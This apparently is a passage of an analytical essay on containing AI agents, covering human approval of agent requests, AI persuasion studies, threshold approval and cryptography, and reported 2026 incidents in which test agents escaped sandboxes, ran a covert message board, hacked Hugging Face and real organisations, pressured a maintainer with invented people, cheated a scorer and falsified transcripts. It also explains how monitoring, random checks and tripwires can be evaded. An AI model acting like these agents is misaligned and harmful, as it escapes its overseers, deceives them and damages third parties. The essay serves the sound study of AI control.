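*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a broader objection. Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who builds whatever it designs without fully understanding the designs. Alice then becomes the AI's "arms and legs", even if it never persuades her to open the box. This argument is strong for inventions that nobody can check, but weaker where a small program can check the answer, as with the factors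 of a number. The page also calls the debate "rather quaint", since companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet.

### How people handle approvals

In most products, the gatekeeper is now just a person who clicks "allow" or "deny". Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. How often people approve requests they should refuse matters more.

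Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action approved 40% of those seven. The figure falls to 32% without a fairly innocent phone call to an airport, which most people allowed. The remaining six included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made people careless, but the requests only described each action and didn't argue for it.

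Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, 61% still did so. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the results give little reason to hope that warnings alone will make people check.

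*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

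People can also let an attack in without approving anything unusual. In the exercise at Anthropic described earlier, the employee gave the coding agent a malicious prompt. The employee was authorized to start the agent, so no permission check failed when it sent out credentials. The company says a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. When staff later discussed the prompt in an internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents also read that chat.

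### How persuasive AI systems are

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an agent asking for access. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions while talking to an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to build a website tried to get access to the user's whole home directory, far more than the job required. Across the scenarios, participants' decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some would presumably have decided that way without persuasion, so the AI's effect is smaller than this figure.

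Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated:

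| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a further experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

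Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a boundary, because an agent needs an approval to last only until the action takes place.

These were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and a 13-point shift on a policy question is weak evidence of whether a trained operator would break a rule. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points in experiments with 14,779 people, but found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India that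 Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change beliefs and behaviour, but its success differed between countries and between politics, finance and health. When the AI was given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate, it did worse on one measure in the health studies than on-screen cards with made-up reviews.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on trained staff guarding a real system. The evidence shows that current AI systems can outperform skilled humans at persuasion by text, but not that they, or a superintelligence, could persuade any person of any claim.

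### Approval by several people

One defence is to require several people to agree. In the Guillotine design, five of seven administrators must agree before the restrictions on the AI can be loosened. If an agent can persuade each of them with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of persuading at least five is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{7}\binom{7}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{7-i}.$$

| Chance of persuading one person | Chance of persuading at least five of seven |
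|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 65% | 53% |
| 90% | 97% |

Requiring five of seven people to approve helps a lot against a mediocre persuader but hardly at all against an excellent one. If an agent has more than about a 75% chance of persuading each person, it is more likely to persuade at least five of the seven than to persuade one particular person. This calculation optimistically assumes that the seven decide independently. If they all read the same misleading report, they may all make the same mistake, so they need separate sources of information.

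Cryptography can ensure that no smaller group opens the boundary by itself. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret key s among n people so that any k of them can recover it and fewer learn nothing. For k = 2, pick a random number a and a prime number larger than s, and give person x the share

$$f(x) = s + ax,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by the prime. With s = 7, a = 3 and the prime 11, the first three people get 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine both a and s. One share alone fits every possible s equally well, so no amount of intelligence can extract the key from it. The mathematics is independent of the agent's ability, but the judgement of the people who hold the shares isn't.

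### Fewer and better-informed decisions

Owners can also take some decisions away from the people on duty. The first version of Anthropic's office agent ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to grant it an exception, so a tired or persuaded user could not approve anything that would let it out. By contrast, in the company's coding tool, a program outside the sandbox can run a command without the sandbox if the user agrees. Anthropic later moved the office agent's main loop out of the virtual machine for reliability, but the machine still confines the code the agent runs. Even when no user can lift a boundary, developers can change it in the next update, so their approvals need protecting as well.

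Fixed boundaries leave people fewer decisions to make, but don't necessarily make them more careful with the rest. In Yan's study, a second group saw 10 requests instead of 18 because a model had approved the harmless ones, yet they still let through 46% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

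Giving approvers better information may help more. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action. The software that enforces the boundary could therefore write the approval request, showing what the action would change and whether the change could be undone, and leave out the agent's explanation. The agent then couldn't persuade the approver with its argument, although a capable agent could still choose actions that look harmless. Where people need to read the agent's words, limiting the length and speed of its messages may help. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

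A second AI can advise the person too. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, private warnings from an older, weaker model cut the success rate of hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warnings also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. But when the honest coding agent asked for a folder it needed, warned users typically applied least privilege by offering narrower access instead of refusing. The adviser also judges text, however, and a more able agent would probably be better at getting past it.

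### One success against the risk of being caught

Some people expect a superintelligence to talk its way out, arguing that it needs to succeed only once. Others reply that persuasion is never certain and that a failed attempt may give the agent away. The Oxford paper adds that the risk of being caught would itself push an oracle to behave better.

Both arguments fit in one formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the agent caught and stopped with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is

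$$\frac{s}{s+r}.$$

With s = 1% and r = 10%, that is about 9%. If r is only 0.1%, it rises to 91%, and if failed attempts carry no risk at all, the agent is certain to succeed eventually. A more persuasive agent would have a higher s, and probably a lower r as well, because it could make its attempts look like ordinary work. It could also wait for a moment when success was likely. The hopeful argument therefore weakens as agents become more capable.

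At present r is probably close to zero for most agents, because a denied request has no consequences. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. An owner could raise r by recording every refusal and suspending an agent that keeps asking for access its task doesn't need. That works only if someone reads the record and is willing to suspend a useful agent.

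## Do the escapes of 2026 show that containment fails or that it was done badly?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had records of this kind, and some of its staff read them. Over about six weeks they saw agents in a test environment reach the internet, probe the internal network and take over a shared server. The tests continued anyway, apart from a short break in early July, and that month the agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have both published long accounts, so we can ask which part of the boundary failed and whether a better one was available.

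### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this, to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access. The only permitted connection out of the container was to a package proxy, an internal OpenAI server with internet access that fetched software packages for the agents.

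The proxy ran another company's software, which had flaws nobody knew about. Agents in earlier training runs had used one of them to get onto the internet by 26 May. They had also begun leaving messages for each other on the proxy, since all of them could reach it. The technical report by OpenAI records what its staff noticed and how they responded:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
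| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped it |
| 27 June | Agents in ExploitGym probing the internal network and exchanging messages | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs, after the proxy had crashed, that agents had administrator control of it | Took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
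| 19 July | Unusual use of the proxy's credentials | Investigated and began stopping the test |

By 8 July the agents had regained internet access through another unknown flaw in the proxy. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May.

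METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 had communicated with each other, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

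Many of the agents had a task that was probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack could not have improved their results.

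By 19 July agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and could reach secrets stored in its cloud. They got in partly through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found three cases in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner. The models got in through common weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no login.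 Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

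The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

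Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI says this was not an escape. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of their virtual machines.

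### The dispute

Many security practitioners blame these incidents on neglected precautions. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story. After Anthropic's disclosure, he wrote in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the lessons were the same and that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, worries that AI companies have come to see failure rates as good when they would alarm a security engineer, and objects that "detection is not containment".

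Many safety researchers see the escapes as an alignment failure, in which the models pursued something their developers didn't want, and expect the problem to get worse as ability grows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks there might not be another. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later recognised that misaligned strategies had driven it.

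OpenAI's training data partly supports the safety researchers. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in ways nobody had intended, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. In the ExploitGym tests, agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. But OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and working with other agents, so the trend may reflect what OpenAI rewarded more than the model's ability.

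Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that OpenAI didn't use them. They also say that security for AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

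Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates why the agents tried to escape from why they succeeded. Their training explains why they tried, but they succeeded because something in the boundary let them through. The reason they succeeded is what matters for access control, because it is supposed to hold whatever the agent wants. For each incident, one can ask which assumption behind the boundary was false and whether engineers already knew of a stricter design that didn't need that assumption.

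### Which assumption failed

| Incident | Assumption that failed | Stricter known design |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages between agents | Agents in separate containers can't communicate | A separate read-only set of packages for each agent |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | The package proxy has no exploitable flaw | Packages copied in beforehand, with no live connection to the internet |
| OpenAI: access to its own cluster | A program that takes over the proxy can't get any further | Prompt repair of known flaws, and a separate network for anything agents can reach |
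| Anthropic: four break-ins | The test environment has no internet connection | A separate firewall that blocks outgoing traffic by default, checked before each run |
| AISI: actions against real people | Agents will use the open internet only for their task | Tools installed in advance, or access to a few download sites only |

Anthropic's incidents fit the practitioners' account best. The barrier the models had been told about didn't exist, so they didn't have to defeat one. A firewall that blocks everything by default would have stopped even a much more capable agent, unless the agent found a flaw in it.

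Enforcement did not fail at AISI either. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and the harm came through access that the institute had granted on purpose, as it did through the approved address in Anthropic's office product. The industry coalition CoSAI likewise treats what an agent can reach and what it may do there as separate limits. AISI is now building finer network controls for these tests. It had opened the internet to find out what agents could do with the same resources as a human attacker, and the new controls will make that harder to measure.

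The OpenAI case is harder to judge, because there the agents did defeat working security software. The messages between agents are the simplest part. The proxy served as one of Lampson's storage channels, because one agent could leave something there for another to read. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI withdrew the credential that the agents shared and restricted what they could ask the proxy to do. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and METR found that it required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages, so repairing flaws could not have closed this channel. Giving each agent its own copy of the packages would have closed it for agents of any ability, but would have required more storage and preparation.

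The route to the internet also depended on the proxy. On 9 July an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine that held its container and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the proxy, which was the one exception to those controls. If OpenAI had copied the packages in beforehand, there would have been no exception to exploit. A verified kernel under the containers would not have prevented this step, because the flaw was in the proxy.

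OpenAI has since removed the proxy from this environment, but it had also switched ExploitGym off, so the removal doesn't prove that the tests could have run without the proxy. Still, copying in a set of checked packages seems enough for a test whose tasks are known in advance. Stopping the test on 5 July would have been even simpler. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that known methods would have prevented this attack.

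### What the precautions would have left

Preventing this attack would not necessarily have contained the agents. Without the proxy, they could still have escaped their containers, leaving the virtual machine and the network controls as the main barriers. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of an August test in which an agent repeatedly escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blamed the many features that such a machine exposes to attack. OpenAI now requires a smaller kind of virtual machine for this work, with two separate layers of network control around it.

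The number of agents matters as well. If each of N agents independently finds a way out with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents escapes is about 86%. If agents can exchange messages, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest. The 86% figure assumes that agents act independently, which agents running the same model don't, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests why a sandbox that has held in thousands of runs may not hold in the next batch.

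Better alignment would lower p, because fewer agents would try to escape. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers' agents get. A hundredfold reduction in p would cut the risk in the example above from 86% to 2%, but over 50 such batches the risk would reach 63%. If the boundary has no opening that an agent can use, p is zero, and the risk stays at zero however many agents run.

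An opening is easy to remove when the job can be done without it, as this test probably could. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) assesses the argument and harshly criticizes OpenAI's security, including its failure to repair a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. But Green also describes a case from September, after OpenAI had announced its stricter controls, when the company paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through a basic network service. Either the new controls were not all in place by then, or it is hard to find every opening even when looking for them.

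In a later passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package store. Email, workplace chat and shared documents could carry such instructions between people's personal agents, and an agent that passes them on could spread them like a computer worm. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the package store would have worked for OpenAI, but these channels can't be separated in the same way because people use them to communicate with each other.

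### Hindsight and selective disclosure

Everyone who says that a precaution would have prevented one of these incidents already knows which route the agents took. For any known route, someone can name a control that would have blocked it. This doesn't show that the person would have chosen that control beforehand, or that the agents had no other route.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff rightly ignored that month. Without that number, it is hard to judge how careless OpenAI was to let the test continue on 27 June. The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to judge, because by then the staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of a server, and they restarted the tests with the same kind of server in the same position.

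The companies also control most of the evidence. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the question that matters most for containment. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public, though METR says its report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it admits it was conscious that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that serious incidents should lead to compulsory investigations with full access, like those that follow plane crashes.

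Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and includes none of the company's employees' reasoning. So although outsiders know a good deal about how the agents escaped, they know very little about why the people in charge let the tests continue.

Even the raw records are imperfect. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined to try to fool the scorer. The changes it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. A more capable agent would presumably leave fewer traces, so a search of old records is most likely to miss the most worrying incidents.

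We also can't tell from these cases how often containment fails. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta, too, disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Other developers may not have looked, or may not have disclosed what they found. Boundaries that held produce no incident reports. AISI's count of 10 runs in 122 has a clear total, unlike most of the evidence, but it measures how often agents misused an open connection, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would have got through a closed one.

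## Could a superintelligent agent find a way out that nobody has foreseen?

The agents that got loose in 2026 did so in ways that researchers had warned of ten years earlier. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) says that a container for testing an AI of unknown intelligence should, among other things, block internet access, stop the AI from altering its own log files, and keep experiments on the same hardware from signalling to each other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks.) At OpenAI, agents reached the internet, falsified parts of their transcripts and ran a message board.

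Engineers can fix a failure that is already on a list. A superintelligence might find one that isn't.

### What the model leaves out

A proof covers only what was modelled, which can leave out serious flaws such as Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers published in 2018. For about twenty years before that, processors had been executing instructions based on guesses about what a program would do next. Chip designers knew this, but hardly anyone realised that it could leak secrets. An agent far more able than those researchers might find another such flaw and not disclose it.

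Carlsmith (2025) warns in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an advanced AI might use strategies that humans could never have come up with and so can't block in advance. It might also use strategies that humans wouldn't recognise as harmful even while watching them, so supervision wouldn't help either. People who work on AI alignment have traditionally doubted that a box could hold a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "sooner or later, it will out." Carlsmith thinks the possibility of unforeseen or unrecognised strategies is the main reason for this doubt.

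Developers could limit the agent's ability as well as its access, by measuring what it can do and removing dangerous knowledge, but this can't solve the problem for a superintelligence, which is by definition much better than humans at nearly everything, including hacking. Carlsmith adds that how much better it is still matters if somewhat weaker AI systems are helping to guard it.

An agent could also break out while pursuing a goal other than escape. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It explores everything the game does, and it treats programming errors no differently from intended features such as jumping. Human players have already found errors that let them run their own code inside a Mario game. The AI could use one to set its score to 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, the most the game can store. If the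 software running the game copies the score into a larger space, an even higher score is possible there, so the AI has an incentive to break into that software too. It would then be running on an ordinary server, where it might discover the internet.

These arguments show that nobody can be sure of having foreseen every way out, but not that a way out always exists. A single barrier can close many paths that nobody has listed, and even strong pessimists accept this. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that one could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. They agree that such an AI would be safe, but object that it would also be useless.

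### Why developers open the box

Yudkowsky and Soares think safety is lost as soon as people let the AI affect the world, because the AI can use any channel to do things people don't want. This is true of most channels, but a narrow one, such as the payment gate, limits how much harm the AI can do.

They have in mind using the AI to invent technology that no human could. They compare checking such an invention to understanding a machine built by an advanced alien race with a reason to trick us. Limiting how many designs the AI may send out would help little, since one harmful design could be enough.

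They also say that developers no longer try to isolate their systems. Companies train AI on computers with internet connections, let it run arbitrary code, and give it access to people's emails, photos and calendars because that makes the products more profitable. A company that held back would lose out to a more reckless competitor.

The events of 2026 partly support them. AISI gave its agents open internet access on purpose, and Anthropic now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. But OpenAI did try to isolate its agents during dangerous tests, and tightened that isolation afterwards. An agent doesn't need an unforeseen way out if its developers give it open access. But companies choose to give that access, and they might still be able to build an enclosure that an agent can't escape.

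### Limits that bind every agent

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the think tank RAND, are more hopeful. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they propose that engineers could build safeguards on the limits that computation, information theory and physics place on every agent, however intelligent. The engineers would treat a superintelligence like any other attacker, stating exactly what they assume it can do and then choosing components that should withstand it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain such a system.

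Researchers at Google DeepMind have drawn up a similar list of limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, conclude from it that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The limits differ in how much they help a defender:

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information theory | Working out a random secret with no information about it | Getting the information some other way |
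| Energy needed to compute | Trying every possible 256-bit key on an ordinary computer | A shortcut that avoids trying them all |
| Computational complexity | A fast method for every case of certain problems, if unproved conjectures are true | Fast methods for particular cases |
| Speed of light | Affecting a distant place before a signal could reach it | Anything slower |
| Real time | Instant results from experiments on living things or societies | Planning with existing knowledge |

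The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a computer erased only one bit for each possible 256-bit key, it would need

$$2^{256} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{56}\ \text{J},$$

which is about three trillion times the energy the Sun gives off in ten billion years. But a clever attacker wouldn't try every key. It would look for a weakness in the cipher, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have none.

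Complexity theory doesn't settle whether a superintelligent agent could find an unforeseen way out. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory's limits often describe only the worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem. CSER raised much the same objection to the proof that a superintelligence can't be contained. For access control, the objection favors the attacker, because a problem that is hard in general can still be easy for the particular key that protects a system.

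The conjectures could also be false. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Refuting it wouldn't by itself break any encryption, but it would show that a widely trusted assumption about how hard a problem is to solve can be wrong.

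Every break-in so far has obeyed the laws of physics. A fundamental limit therefore protects a system only if engineers have built the system so that getting in would require violating that limit.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with Alice, who sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. They assume that AIvan becomes more and more able, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding defences:

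1. They keep their keys offline, so AIvan can't get them by breaking into a networked computer.
2. They put equipment in Faraday cages, so that stray radio signals can't give the keys away.
3. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.
4. They use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message.

Post-quantum encryption still assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. The one-time pad doesn't. To see why, number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. Alice adds one key number to each letter of her message and subtracts 26 from any total above 25:

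| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | P (15) | A (0) | Y (24) |
| Key | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Sent | A (0) | E (4) | H (7) |

Bob subtracts the same key and reads PAY. AIvan sees only AEH. If the key was 11, 4, 9, the message was PAY, but if it was 13, 4, 9, the message was NAY, and if it was 9, 10, 20, the message was RUN. Each of the 17,576 possible three-letter messages fits exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely because Alice picked hers at random. So for every message m and every intercepted text c of the same length,

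$$P(m \mid c) = P(m).$$

After intercepting the message, AIvan knows no more about its contents than before. With a faster computer it could list all 17,576 possible messages sooner, but it would have no reason to prefer any of them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s, and the proof holds for an attacker of any ability.

The proof assumes that the key is truly random, that Alice and Bob never use it twice, and that AIvan has no information about it. The Soviet Union reused parts of some pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of the messages. The pad doesn't hide when Alice writes or how much. It also doesn't prevent AIvan from altering the message on the way, but Alice and Bob can make undetected changes as unlikely as they want by using some extra random key to check each message.

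Long keys are no longer a great obstacle, since a one-terabyte drive holds enough random data for about 1.7 billion emails of 600 characters. The difficulty is keeping AIvan away from the pad and the messages. Someone has to make the pad and carry a copy to Bob, Alice has to write her message on some device, and Bob has to read it on another. AIvan could ignore the encrypted text and go after any of these, or try to persuade Alice or Bob. Disconnecting the devices helps but isn't always enough. The Stuxnet malware reached machines in an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. New physics wouldn't change the arithmetic of the pad, but it might let AIvan see through the shielding.

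AIvan is also an outsider, and Alice loses nothing by keeping it out. If she wanted AIvan to answer her emails, she would have to let it read them. Encryption can protect secrets from an agent only if the agent doesn't need them for its job.

### Is it enough to buy time?

Each defence in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's case makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and makes it more likely that somebody notices the attack and responds, so no single defence has to be perfect. Babcock and colleagues had proposed a similar design in 2016, in which an AI has to break through the inner layers before it can attack an outer one, and alarms alert the developers so that they can shut it down before it gets further.

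They also classed containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely hinders it. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but probably not for an AI that could improve itself.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It agrees that control is valuable early on, because it buys time to find a better solution, but says control probably can't last. It quotes a joke by James Mickens, later one of Guillotine's designers, who divided all attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password is probably enough to stop anyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop.

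The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary computer security assumes people know which programs are on their side, attackers have fewer resources than a state, and attackers can't overthrow the legal order. A hostile superintelligence might violate all three assumptions, so the project wants to ensure that AI has no wish to attack. It concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, so the dispute is partly about how capable AI will become.

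Whether buying time is enough depends on what happens to the risk in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 5% chance of breaking out in the first year:

| Yearly risk after that | Chance of a break-out within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 9% | 10% |
| Stays at 5% | 23% | 64% |
| Doubles every year until it reaches 100% | 92% | 100% |

A temporary barrier can become a lasting one if defenders improve faster than the agent. If the agent improves faster, the barrier only postpones the break-out, but the delay is still worth having if people use it to find another solution.

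Detecting the agent helps only if people can still stop it. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Some of these tools would also badly disrupt services that society depends on. People therefore have to detect the agent and respond before it escapes.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why checking an agent's actions may not stop it from breaking out. Checking everything can be too expensive, and checking can be too slow. If people check one action in a hundred at random and a break-out takes five actions, there is a 95% chance that they check none of the five. If it takes a thousand, they will almost certainly check some, but the agent might finish before anyone responds.

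Some alarms work even when nobody understands the agent's strategy. For example, an alarm on a file that should never change goes off no matter why the file changed. Babcock and colleagues call such checks tripwires and want to prevent the AI from removing them or inspecting them in detail. But a tripwire detects only the effects its designer thought to watch for, so a strategy that avoids those effects would go unnoticed.

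### Who could find the missing assumptions?

Carlsmith expects that blocking superhuman strategies will take superhuman work. Weaker or more specialised AI systems that people have good reason to trust could do some of it. He calls relying on AI that might secretly side with the agent "extremely dicey", because a superintelligence might cooperate with the AIs supervising it in ways that humans couldn't detect.

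That is too pessimistic about help that people can check, such as the xv6 proofs. People can also test any missing assumption that an AI reports. But if an untrusted AI reports none, that isn't evidence that none exist, since it may have found one and not reported it.

Carlsmith makes an exception for areas where defence has a large built-in advantage. Software would be one such area if Dalrymple is right that the defender wins there. In that case, superhuman help matters most for the hardware and everything else the proofs leave out.

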